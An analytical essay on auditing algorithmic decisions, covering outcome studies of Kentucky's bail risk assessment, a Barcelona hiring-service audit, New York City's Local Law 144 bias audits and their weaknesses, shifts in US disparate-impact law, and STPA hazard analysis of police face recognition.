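Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used records of more than a million criminal cases to compare what happened to defendants before and after the law. In the first months, the share released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points (also reported in The Intercept, 2020). More than half of this increase had disappeared by the start of 2016 as judges returned to their old habits, so an evaluation that ended in autumn 2011 would have overstated the reform's lasting effect.

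The number of people who left jail changed much less, presumably in part because some defendants would have paid their bail anyway. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that full compliance by judges would have raised the release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points, but it rose by only 4.

White defendants gained more from the law than Black defendants did. Stevenson attributed the difference to geography rather than to a biased formula or biased judges. Judges in largely white counties followed the lenient recommendation more readily than judges in counties with more Black defendants. Once she allowed for different regional trends, the law had no effect on the racial gap in detention.

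An invented example shows how this can happen. County P has 800 white and 100 Black defendants, and its judges raise the rate of lenient bail by 20 percentage points for both groups. County Q has 200 white and 400 Black defendants, and its judges raise the rate by 5 percentage points for both groups.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra lenient decisions in P | 160 of 800 | 20 of 100 |
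| Extra lenient decisions in Q | 10 of 200 | 20 of 400 |
| Both counties | 170 of 1,000 (17 points) | 40 of 500 (8 points) |

White defendants gain more than twice as much leniency as Black defendants, even though no judge in either county treats the races differently. The totals would be the same if every judge in both counties raised leniency by 17 points for white defendants and 8 for Black defendants. In the terms of the opening section, the two court systems are extensionally equal at state level, but they need different remedies. The remedy in the first is to persuade the judges of County Q to use the recommendation, whereas in the second it has to address discrimination by every judge.

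Here the analyst can separate the two explanations by splitting the figures by county, as Stevenson did. This is still an outcome check, and a good one. But the analyst has to think of splitting them this way, and the split doesn't explain why judges responded in one county but not in another.

Later work suggests that geography may not fully explain the gap. Albright examined decisions from 2011 to 2013 and found that before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants were 10 percentage points more likely to receive it, although the recommendation was the same for both. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. If judges had always followed it, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than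 white defendants to get lenient bail, because their scores were higher on average. In practice they were 9.3 points less likely. An earlier study by Albright, described in The Intercept, found that judges overruled the recommendation more often for Black defendants with moderate scores. This suggests that judges treated similar defendants unequally, but differences between judges' overall habits can produce part of the same pattern, as the two counties show.

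*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* explains why such disputes are hard to settle. Judges may see relevant facts that the data omit. They may also be using race as a rough guide to risk, which is a different fault from prejudice.

Stevenson measured the effect of the whole 2011 law on judges' behaviour, while Albright tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation by comparing defendants on either side of the boundary between moderate and high risk. After the law, defendants with a score of 13 came with a lenient recommendation and those with 14 did not, and the rate of lenient bail differed at that boundary by 13.7 percentage points. Before the law, when judges had the risk levels but no recommendation, the difference was 6.1 percentage points, so it grew by 7.6. Albright lowers this estimate to 6.2 because judges had apparently consulted the risk levels in only about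 81% of cases before the law made it compulsory. This is still a large effect, since only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 received lenient bail.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge, because if a released defendant commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the recommendation. Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that judges respond to pressures that a table of bail decisions doesn't record. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to their usual behavior soon after. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, who cited risk scores selectively, when they helped justify a harsh decision. A researcher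 could learn about this selective use only by talking to judges or watching them work.

### The case for judging by outcomes

Despite these gaps, finding the Kentucky effect required an outcome check. An attribute check would have given the same result in May and July 2011 because the formula hadn't changed. Judges had changed how they used it, and this affected which defendants they released.

Outcomes can also disprove a designer's account of a system. A diagram of the Kentucky reform would have shown a score, a recommendation and a judge who follows it. Someone could have predicted the 37-point rise from that diagram, but the records showed a rise of 4 points. This is a problem for control-structure analysis too, because an analyst who maps a system from its written procedures may map something that doesn't exist.

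Outcomes matter in employment law because a rejected applicant can rarely prove what an employer intended or inspect the software used to reject her. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends disparate-impact law as one of the few existing ways to hold employers to account for automated hiring. Under that law, a gap in results raises the question of whether the test measures what the job requires. Kassam and Marino are less hopeful about the applicant's chances, since she must identify the practice responsible, gather the statistics and answer the employer's claim of business necessity.

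The moral argument is that people care whether they get the job, the treatment or their freedom, and a score matters to them because of its consequences. Kasy and Abebe base their approach on this. They distinguish what they call merit, the quantity an organisation wants to predict (such as a defendant's chance of reoffending), from the outcome that matters to the person (such as days in jail). The usual fairness tests check whether people of equal merit receive equal treatment. An employer who could predict productivity perfectly and hired purely for profit would pass these tests, however unequal the results and regardless of why some people were less productive.

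Kasy and Abebe propose to estimate what an algorithm does to inequality or welfare. The analyst first chooses the outcome, the measure of inequality and the population, which are moral choices. She then calculates

change in inequality = α × average of [Δw(x) × n(x)].

Here Δw(x) is how much a new algorithm changes the chance of selection for a person with features x, n(x) is how much selecting such a person changes the chosen measure, and α is the share of the population that the algorithm covers. The hardest term to estimate is n(x), because it requires cases in which similar people received different decisions for reasons unrelated to their prospects, ideally because of an experiment.

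They tried this approach on the COMPAS data, comparing the real scores with two hypothetical sets. The first lowered every Black defendant's score by a point and raised every white defendant's by a point. The second predicted reoffending perfectly.

| Scores | Reoffended, among high scorers (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) | Gap in days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 12.2 |
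| Real | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 23.5 |
| Perfect | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 23.0 |

By the standard test, which compares how often high scorers of each race reoffend, fairness improves from the top row to the bottom. But the racial gap in jail time nearly doubles from the first row to the second, and with perfect scores both groups spend longer in jail than they do now. The gap falls by half a day at the last step, although Kasy and Abebe write that it grows at every step. Inequality among all defendants rises sharply at that last step, with the spread of the middle half widening from 25 days to 60. All the jail figures rest on the assumption that the score was as good as random among defendants with the same recorded features, which Kasy and Abebe themselves call a strong assumption.

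Outcomes can also show whose interests an organisation puts first, even if its mission statement says otherwise. Kasy and Abebe infer from an organisation's decisions how much weight it would have to give each person's welfare for those decisions to make sense. Suppose a place on a programme costs 100, and the organisation accepts people who would gain 50 but refuses people who would gain 200. Accepting the first group makes sense only if a unit of benefit to them is worth more than 100 / 50 = 2. Refusing the second makes sense only if a unit of benefit to them is worth less than 100 / 200 = 0.5. The organisation is therefore acting as if a unit of benefit to the first group mattered more than four times as much as a unit to the second. The analyst needs a good estimate of what each person would gain, but not access to the software.

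Kassam and Marino reach a similar position from the philosophy of racism. They start from structural theories, such as Charles Mills's, which locate racism in institutions that keep some groups below others, whether or not anyone intends it. On this view, an algorithm is racially discriminatory if its use harms marginalised people in ways that add to the existing hierarchy. Equal error rates don't rule this out, because the same error can do more damage in one community than in another. Kassam and Marino take an example from the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who argues that wrongful imprisonment has worse side effects in Black communities, which already suffer from heavy policing. He would therefore require a higher risk score to detain a Black suspect than a white one.

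Kassam and Marino regard different thresholds for Black and white defendants as justified because they judge the practice by its effect on the groups, not by whether its rules treat both groups the same. Many people will balk at that conclusion. A white defendant would stay in jail while a Black defendant with the same score went home, and the white defendant could fairly object that he is not responsible for the hierarchy. Judging by effects can also miss complaints about procedure. If an office refuses someone without a hearing, that person can have a complaint even if a hearing would have ended the same way, and counting refusals will not reveal it.

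## Outcome audits in practice: Barcelona and New York

Stevenson understood the Kentucky bail figures better after splitting them by county. A recent audit of a job service in Barcelona went much further, splitting hiring records by salary, contract, sector, age and origin. New York City requires much less. Since July 2023, employers there that use certain hiring software have had to publish a set of ratios every year. The Barcelona audit found gaps that a New York audit would mostly have missed, although its author overstates the contrast.

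### Equal hiring, unequal shortlists

Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, runs a service that finds candidates for employers. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 entries from its records for September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times.

She divides the process into seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst translates the requirements into filters and keywords, then searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. TalentClue returns a list of profiles, from which the analyst picks a shortlist. The employer then interviews candidates and decides whom to hire. Analysts keep no record of their keywords, filters or reasons for passing someone over. The available filters include sex and age,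 so an analyst could exclude every woman from a search without leaving any trace.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. These shares imply that women's hiring rate was about 0.93 times men's, above the 0.80 warning threshold. The shortlists were less equal. The table gives the share of entries in which the candidate was shortlisted.

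| Type of job | Women | Men | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men in part-time and low-paid jobs but worse in full-time and better-paid ones. The gap was much larger in some sectors. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of shortlisted ones, so they reached the shortlist at 0.46 times the men's rate. In healthcare, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points between matching and shortlisting. The vacancies matched with women also had minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average. They were lower in 15 of 20 sectors, so women's concentration in low-paid sectors can't fully explain the difference.

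People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but none appear in the data.

### How well the findings hold up

Galdón-Clavell says equal hiring masked these gaps, but hiring and shortlisting are different stages, so the gaps weren't simply hidden in a total. In her yearly figures, the overall gap in shortlisting was about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 points in 2022. An analyst who compared men's and women's shortlisting rates in 2017 would have noticed the problem without splitting the data by salary or contract. The hiring figure also comes from the agency's poorest records, because the agency doesn't systematically collect information on what happens after it sends a shortlist.

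The audit compares many groups at the 5% significance level, so about one comparison in 20 will look significant by chance even if no real gaps exist. The low ratios for mid-salary and full-time jobs meet a much stricter threshold (p < 0.001), so the number of comparisons can't explain them. However, the p-values understate the uncertainty because the test assumes that entries are independent, and entries for the same candidate or vacancy are not. The mid-salary ratio is also close to the warning mark of 0.80, and another 13 shortlisted women per 10,000 entries would have raised it to that level.

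A bigger problem is that the records contain no data on skills, work experience or specific qualifications, so Galdón-Clavell couldn't compare equally qualified men and women. They do include education. Candidates with degrees or other higher education reached shortlists about 40% less often than high-school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were entry-level. Women make up about 60% of candidates in several of the more educated categories, but only 37% of those with just a secondary certificate. Analysts who avoid overqualified candidates would therefore shortlist fewer women even if they ignored sex. But this explanation doesn't fit the table well, because overqualification should matter most in low-paid jobs, where women did as well as men.

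The absence of over-55s is probably an artefact. Biased analysts might keep older people off shortlists, but they are unlikely to have removed all of them from the list of registered candidates. An age limit in registration or in the data extract seems a more likely reason that none appear among nearly half a million entries. Galdón-Clavell mentions this possibility, but still counts the absence among the five disparities she thinks a simpler audit would miss.

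She is more careful about small groups, whose results she calls indicative. Non-binary candidates account for 285 entries, of which 10 led to a shortlist, whereas about 34 would have at the men's rate. Those 285 entries could belong to a few dozen people. The agency forwarded none of these candidates to an employer, but it forwarded only about 0.5% of entries even for Spanish candidates, so only one or two would be expected. Some of the other figures are inconsistent. The paper gives 242 as the number of candidates from outside the EU and 0.077% as the share forwarded to employers, but one person out of 242 is 0.4%. It also states that 24% of records lack the candidate's gender, but counts more than 240,000 men and as many women among 497,000 entries.

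An EU research programme funded this audit, but Galdón-Clavell's company, Eticas, sells thorough audits and could benefit from the conclusion that simple ones miss a great deal.

Even so, the gaps in full-time and mid-salary shortlisting are probably real, and Galdón-Clavell found them by counting outcomes. An auditor can evidently work in much finer detail than the whole-system level that Jatho and colleagues complain about without analysing who controls what, though she may not be able to explain what she finds. The gaps may come from the pool of candidates, from TalentClue's filtering or from the analysts' choices, and Galdón-Clavell accepts that her data can't separate the three. She does rule out candidates' preferences as a cause of the full-time gap, because analysts do the matching. But one of her charts describes the salary bands as those of the "role applied to", and if candidates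 apply for particular jobs, their preferences matter. Her description of the stages identifies the missing evidence. A log of each search, with the filters used and the profiles left out, would make it much easier to separate the analyst's influence from the platform's.

### What New York requires

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's rules define this as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions. The employer must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates who live in the city.

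The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), describes what the auditor has to calculate. The main figure is the disparate impact ratio, which is a group's rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If the software selects people, the rate is the share of a group that it selects. If it gives scores, the rate is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor calculates a ratio for each sex, for each race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. The combinations matter because gaps between them can cancel out when sex and race are measured separately. If the software selects 60 of 100 Black men, 40 of 100 Black women, 40 of 100 white men and 60 of 100 white women, each sex and each race has a rate of 50%, but the ratio for Black women is 40/60, or 0.67.

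The use of the median is harder to defend. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33. The published ratio of 1.0 would be correct, but it would not help a woman judge her chances of an interview before applying.

The required calculations also don't cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Several employers may pool their data, even if they use the software to fill different kinds of jobs, so the average can hide a gap at one employer. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software without breaching it, although other discrimination laws would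 still apply.

The New York audit therefore applies the arithmetic of an outcome check to only one component, the software's recommendations, and leaves out what recruiters do with them. It also can't show why a ratio is low, because it doesn't require auditors to examine the software's inputs or compare equally qualified people.

### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for audits in the autumn of 2023. The students covered 391 employers and spent up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

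These low numbers don't prove that employers broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software is covered. Two companies can use identical software, but only a company that gives the software's score more weight than any other factor needs an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is ignoring the law, has no such software or has decided that its software isn't covered. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Galdón-Clavell overlooks this uncertainty when she describes all 391 as "covered employers".

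The published reports contained 386 ratios, only nine of them below 0.80. Employers may simply be keeping bad results to themselves. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many tools on the market fall below the mark, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with low ratios. (They write that 96% of published reports had ratios above the mark, and Galdón-Clavell repeats the figure. It can't be a share of reports, since there were only 13 distinct ones.)

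*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger sample of 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of them. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which 2.3% of ratios (nine in 386) fell below that mark. The reports in that study had about 30 ratios each, and if 2.3% of ratios fall below 0.80 independently of one another, about half of all reports that size will contain at least one. Neither percentage by itself is much evidence of how common discrimination is. All the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, so an audit by sex alone, like Galdón-Clavell's headline comparison, would have missed them.

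Missing data causes more trouble than the choice of threshold. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the law lets auditors leave these people out of the ratios as long as they report how many there are. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s are selected, and x applicants are of unknown group, then the group's true selection rate lies between

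s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x).

The lower limit is the ratio if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and the software rejected them all, and the upper limit is the ratio if it selected them all. Suppose the software selects 40 of 100 known Black applicants, the highest rate for any group is 45%, and 50 applicants are of unknown race. The published ratio is 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.89, but the true ratio could be from 0.59 to 1.33. Under the lower-limit assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might really be below 0.80. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If the unknown applicants are distributed across groups like the known ones, the figure falls to 28%.

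Some audits were too poor to interpret. A few auditors invented applicants and scored them with a random-number function, so the results contained no information about the software. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, the highest value possible under the law's definition.

In December 2025, the State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to its hotline never reached the right department. City officials had identified one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026)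 reports that the city's enforcement department, under a new commissioner, has more money and staff and has made algorithmic decisions one of its priorities. The alert advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

### Would Barcelona have passed?

Galdón-Clavell writes that an audit limited to overall hiring rates, "such as those mandated under NYC Local Law 144", would have found the Barcelona system non-discriminatory. This is wrong in several respects. A Local Law 144 audit produces ratios, not a finding on discrimination, and it measures selection by the software rather than hiring by the employer. The nearest equivalent in Barcelona's records is the shortlist, where the result would have depended on the year. In 2017 the overall shortlisting rate was about 18% and the gender gap was 6.5 points, which implies a ratio of roughly 0.7. In 2022 the rate was about 9% and the gap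 was 1.3 points, which implies a ratio close to 0.87. Elsewhere in the paper, Galdón-Clavell notes that an audit in 2017 would have reported a large gender gap.

A strict audit of TalentClue's own selections would have been impossible, since nobody recorded which profiles the searches left out. New York's law might not have required an audit anyway. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the law doesn't cover software that scans a bank of CVs for people who haven't applied for a specific position, and Barcelona's analysts search a database of registered job seekers.

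Her broader point still holds, because the law requires no breakdown by salary, contract or age. Even a complete New York audit would not have shown that women's disadvantage was concentrated in full-time and better-paid work.

### Treatment and impact in law

American discrimination law draws a distinction much like the one between attribute checks and outcome checks. An attribute check looks for evidence of **disparate treatment**, which means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. An outcome check looks for evidence of **disparate impact**, which means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.

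The match is only approximate. Disparate treatment depends on the employer's reasons, which no test of a score can establish. An employer who selects by postcode to keep out a minority commits disparate treatment even if the software never uses race as an input. Disparate impact requires more than a low ratio, as the fire service's strength test showed.

In *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, the legal scholar Nachbar goes further and calls unequal outcomes "generally legally irrelevant". In his view, discrimination law prohibits certain ways of making decisions and doesn't require a particular result, so developers can't satisfy it by adjusting software until the outcomes balance. This understates the role of disparate impact in employment, where a rejected applicant can win without proving intent. But Nachbar identifies a real difficulty with adjusting for outcomes. If Barcelona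 Activa moved every woman up the list until its ratio rose from 0.758 to 0.80, it would be using sex to decide who gets a job interview, and the adjusted system would fail an attribute check.

Nachbar's solution is to separate the decision to drop a procedure from the decision about what to replace it with, because the law treats them differently. The agency could abandon a keyword after finding that it excludes women, and then choose a new one based on how well it finds qualified people.

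### The position in late 2026

Several US federal agencies moved in 2026 to stop using disparate impact as a basis for enforcement. The Transportation Department announced in June that it was rescinding part of its disparate-impact regulations, as reported in Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July and will now treat a school policy that harms one group more than others as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, stopped bringing disparate-impact cases in August. By October the EEOC had sent the White House, for review, its proposal to withdraw the hiring guidelines behind the 0.80 mark, as Law360 reported in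 *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the Federal Trade Commission argued that disparate-impact cases exceed its authority and in effect force companies to make decisions based on race. The second argument resembles Nachbar's worry. It holds for a company that adjusts scores by group, but not in general. In the hospital case, Obermeyer's team and the software's maker removed most of the measured gap by changing what the software predicted, without giving it anyone's race.

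These changes bind federal agencies and don't repeal Local Law 144, which never depended on the 0.80 mark, but they could still disrupt the law. The city takes its sex and race categories from the EEO-1, one of the workforce reports that the EEOC wants to abolish. *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026) calls on readers to defend these reports. If the EEO-1 disappears, the city may have to write its own list of categories. The federal retreat also changes employers' incentives, though the effect is hard to predict. Wright and colleagues suspected that companies hid bad audits partly because they feared the EEOC. With less to fear, companies may publish more audits or stop commissioning them.

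European law has a concept similar to disparate impact, called indirect discrimination, but neither EU nor Spanish law sets a numerical threshold like the American 0.80. The EU's AI Act instead regulates the system itself. It classes AI used in employment as high-risk and requires risk management, human oversight and monitoring once the system is in use. These duties are not yet in force. Galdón-Clavell reports that amendments agreed in May 2026 moved the deadline to 2 December 2027.

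The monitoring duty would help with some of what went wrong in Barcelona, since it lasts for the system's whole lifetime and would cover changes like the one between 2017 and 2022. But the duty falls on the provider, which would be TalentClue if the Act covers its software. The agency holds the records of who reached a shortlist, and only the employers reliably know whom they hired. Unless the agency and the employers share this information, TalentClue could monitor its software for years without learning that women were missing out on full-time jobs.

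## How harm is traced through a control structure

If a software company must monitor its product but never learns whom employers hired, it is responsible for something it can't observe. This is a typical way for harm to begin in the accident model that Jatho and colleagues' proposal is based on.

### Accidents as inadequate control

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson argues that accidents happen when nothing adequately enforces the constraints that keep a system safe. A constraint is a limit on behaviour, such as the requirement that a chemical plant's software always open the cooling-water valve before it lets in the catalyst. A broken part can violate a constraint, but so can software that does exactly what its designers asked for.

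A **controller** is a person, organisation or program that steers a process, and a **control action** is a step it takes to do so. **Feedback** is the information the controller receives about the process. According to Leveson, control requires that the controller have a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to find out its state, and a model of how it works. A thermostat's model may have one variable, while a pilot's includes a whole aircraft. Even a competent controller can do harm when its model is wrong. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to open or close and received a signal that it had done so, but the signal detected power reaching the valve, not the valve's position.

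Tracing harm through a control structure differs from explaining an accident as a chain of events, whose starting point is often arbitrary. In 1995, the crew of an airliner near Cali, Colombia, meant to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo. A pilot typed "R" into the navigation computer, which matched it to another beacon, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson gives seven explanations for the mistake, including that the pilot skipped a check, that the chart and the computer used different codes for Rozo, and that no worldwide standard existed for navigation databases. Each would explain the event, so an investigator looking for someone to blame could stop at the pilot. Preventing another accident requires looking at all seven, including those that concern the airline, the chart maker and the standards bodies.

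Leveson defines control broadly enough to include laws, insurance and workplace culture. Leveson and Thomas (2018) write that the model omits no causes. If so, no accident could be evidence against the model, and the test is whether it helps analysts find dangers they would otherwise miss.

**STPA** (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) applies the model before anything has gone wrong. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that lead to them.

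### Losses and hazards

In a typical police search, an investigator uploads a photo of an unknown suspect, and face recognition software returns the most similar faces from a database of known people. More than 3,200 state and local agencies in the US reported using the technology by 2016, according to Jatho and colleagues. Some have trained teams who check the results, while others leave searches to a lone investigator with little or no training. Jatho and colleagues had no access to a police version of the software, so they based their analysis on patents, company descriptions, legal requirements and government testimony.

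The analyst begins with a list of the people affected and what they value. She turns each value into a **loss**, an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Jatho and colleagues list nine:

| Losses to society | Losses to individuals |
| --- | --- |
| Justice, including wrongful convictions and culprits who escape conviction | Life, physical safety or freedom from harassment |
| Public money, staff and time | Opportunities, such as a job or a college place |
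| Opportunities for a whole population or group | Time, money and effort |
| Privacy | Confidence in the justice system |
| | Privacy and autonomy |

She then asks which states of the system could lead to these losses. Such a state is a **hazard** if the designers can do something about it. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but the wind that carries it to a city is not. Jatho and colleagues identify 21 hazards in police face recognition and record which losses each could cause. A wrongful warrant can lead to seven of the nine losses, and an investigator's cognitive bias can lead to all nine. Unequal performance between demographic groups, which most fairness tests would look for, is only one of the 21 hazards.

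Reversing a hazard produces a requirement. If the hazard is that a court issues a warrant for an innocent person who resembles the culprit, the requirement is that courts must not issue warrants on resemblance alone. Anyone who questions the requirement can trace it to the hazard, and from there to losses such as a wrongful conviction or a lost job.

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than seven to ten hazards at this stage, without naming any component, so that analysts don't settle on particular causes too early. The list of 21 includes operator error, mislabelled photos and biased investigators, which Leveson and Thomas would class as causes. An analyst who followed their handbook might start with four hazards: police treat an innocent person as identified, they miss a culprit whose photo they hold, somebody uses the system without authority, and the data leaks. The longer list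 gives more information about face recognition, but it presents biased investigators and wrongful warrants as separate hazards, even though bias is one reason courts issue wrongful warrants.

### The control structure

Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. Commands point down and feedback points up. For each controller, she writes down its responsibilities, what it must know to carry them out and where that information comes from. A simple version for police work might contain three controllers:

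| Controller | Control action | What it needs to know | Feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Issue or refuse a warrant | Whether the evidence points to this person | The officer's application |
| Investigator | Request a warrant | Whether the candidate is the culprit | Similarity score, witnesses, alibi |
| Police department | Set rules and train officers | Whether officers follow the rules | Case reviews, complaints, lawsuits |

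Drawing the structure can reveal a weakness before any further analysis. Here, the court relies on information from the officer whose request it is supposed to check. A witness acts more like a sensor than a controller, because the investigator uses her to find out whether he has the right person.

Leveson and Thomas stress that a downward arrow shows only that somebody can give a command, not that anyone will obey it. This partly answers the objection based on Kentucky's bail reform, that a diagram would have shown judges following a recommendation they often ignored. A careful STPA analyst would have asked what happens when judges overrule the recommendation, but couldn't have predicted how often they would.

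### Developers as controllers

Jatho and colleagues draw two control structures side by side, one for police work and one for software development, and both act on the face recognition software. Leveson's earlier model already had separate structures for development and operation, since an aircraft manufacturer has to design a safe aircraft but doesn't fly it.

Their addition is to break the development of ML into processes that the development team controls. Conventional software has a specification that engineers can examine for dangerous instructions. The behaviour of ML software comes largely from choices about data and models, so Jatho and colleagues analyse those choices as control actions. They divide them among three processes:

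- **Problem framing and data decisions:** the team defines the problem and the measures of success, chooses and processes the photos, and decides how often to update the database.
- **Modelling decisions:** the team chooses the model's complexity, what it optimises in training and how similar two faces must be to count as a match.
- **Deployment, observation and audit:** the team decides how much risk to accept, tests the software before release and monitors its social effects afterwards.

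If the team never updates the photos in the database, for example, the software becomes worse at recognising people as they age. But each update can also add photos that are mislabelled or have been tampered with. A requirement to update often therefore also needs a requirement to check the new photos.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, also treat data scientists as controllers when they change the version or instructions of a language model. The approach makes developers consider social harm while the design is still easy to change. However, developers control only part of what happens to a suspect. They can decide how the software displays a match, but they can't stop an officer from leaving an alibi out of a warrant application.

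### Unsafe control actions

An **unsafe control action** is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context. To find them, the analyst takes each control action in the diagram and asks four questions:

1. Could it cause a hazard if the controller does not provide it?
2. Could it cause a hazard if the controller does provide it?
3. Could it cause a hazard if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order?
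4. Could it cause a hazard if it stops too soon or goes on too long?

The context matters because few actions are always dangerous. Braking an aircraft, for example, is necessary on landing but dangerous during take-off. A complete entry therefore includes the controller, the action, how it goes wrong, the circumstances and the resulting hazard.

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, and include an action of the wrong strength under the second question. Even if they are right, an analyst can still overlook a context, such as a wet runway when she asks whether braking could be dangerous.

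Jatho and colleagues ask whether an action is too weak or too strong instead of asking about its duration. This suits many development decisions, since a team can tolerate too much risk or too little. It suits criminal justice less well, because detention is a control action and much of its harm depends on how long it lasts.

The analysis produces 32 unsafe control actions. One is that the development team doesn't define measures of success that cover social and ethical effects. The analysis links this omission to eight hazards, including false matches, investigators' misplaced confidence and wrongful warrants. The corresponding requirement is that the team define such measures, for example the number of innocent people who become suspects per 1,000 searches.

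Other entries are less reliable. According to one, the software may produce many false matches if either the match threshold or the number of candidates it returns is set too high. This is true of the number of candidates, but if the threshold is a minimum similarity score, as is usual, raising it reduces false matches. A developer who followed the entry literally would lower the threshold and put more innocent people on the list.

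All 32 belong to developers. Jatho and colleagues chose to concentrate on development, but the choice leaves out the people who decide whether to arrest somebody. Applying the handbook's four questions to an investigator's request for a warrant gives an idea of what is missing:

| Problem | Unsafe control action | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not provided | The investigator requests no warrant although independent evidence identifies a dangerous suspect | Request a warrant when independent evidence is sufficient |
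| Provided | The investigator requests a warrant when the only evidence is a face match and a photo lineup based on it | Do not request a warrant on this evidence alone |
| Too early | The investigator requests a warrant before fingerprint results arrive | Wait for results that could clear the suspect, unless delay is dangerous |
| Too long | The investigator leaves a warrant in force after an alibi has cleared the suspect | Withdraw the warrant promptly |

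### From a missing measure to a warrant

The last step is to explain why a controller would do something unsafe. A **loss scenario** describes what causes an unsafe control action, or how a safe one still leads to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four reasons for an unsafe action: the controller breaks down, its decision rules are bad, another controller gives it an unsafe instruction, or its understanding of the situation is wrong. A safe action can also fail after the controller issues it, for example if a department bans arrests based on a match alone and an officer ignores the ban.

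Jatho and colleagues describe a scenario in which police arrest someone who merely looks like the culprit. The account below combines pieces of the scenario from different parts of their paper and adds some detail.

The development team judges its software by accuracy and sets no measure of social success. So nobody asks how often a search makes an innocent person a suspect, and the software displays a similarity score with no warning of this risk. An investigator uploads a blurred photo from a shop camera. The top candidate has a high score, so the investigator wrongly concludes that this is the culprit, and nothing on the screen would correct him.

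The investigator puts the candidate's photo in a lineup with several others and shows it to a witness. She doesn't know that software chose this man because he resembles the person in the camera image. He looks more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup, so she picks him. The investigator treats her choice as independent confirmation. The court sees a face match and an eyewitness, and issues a warrant.

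The witness's choice is much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose she would pick the real culprit 60% of the time, and an innocent suspect with no special resemblance 5% of the time. Her choice then multiplies the odds of guilt by 60 / 5 = 12, which would raise a 50% probability of guilt to 92%. But if she would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, her choice multiplies the odds by only 60 / 50 = 1.2, which would raise the same 50% to 55%. Her choice therefore adds little to the original match, though the investigator believes the two are independent pieces of evidence.

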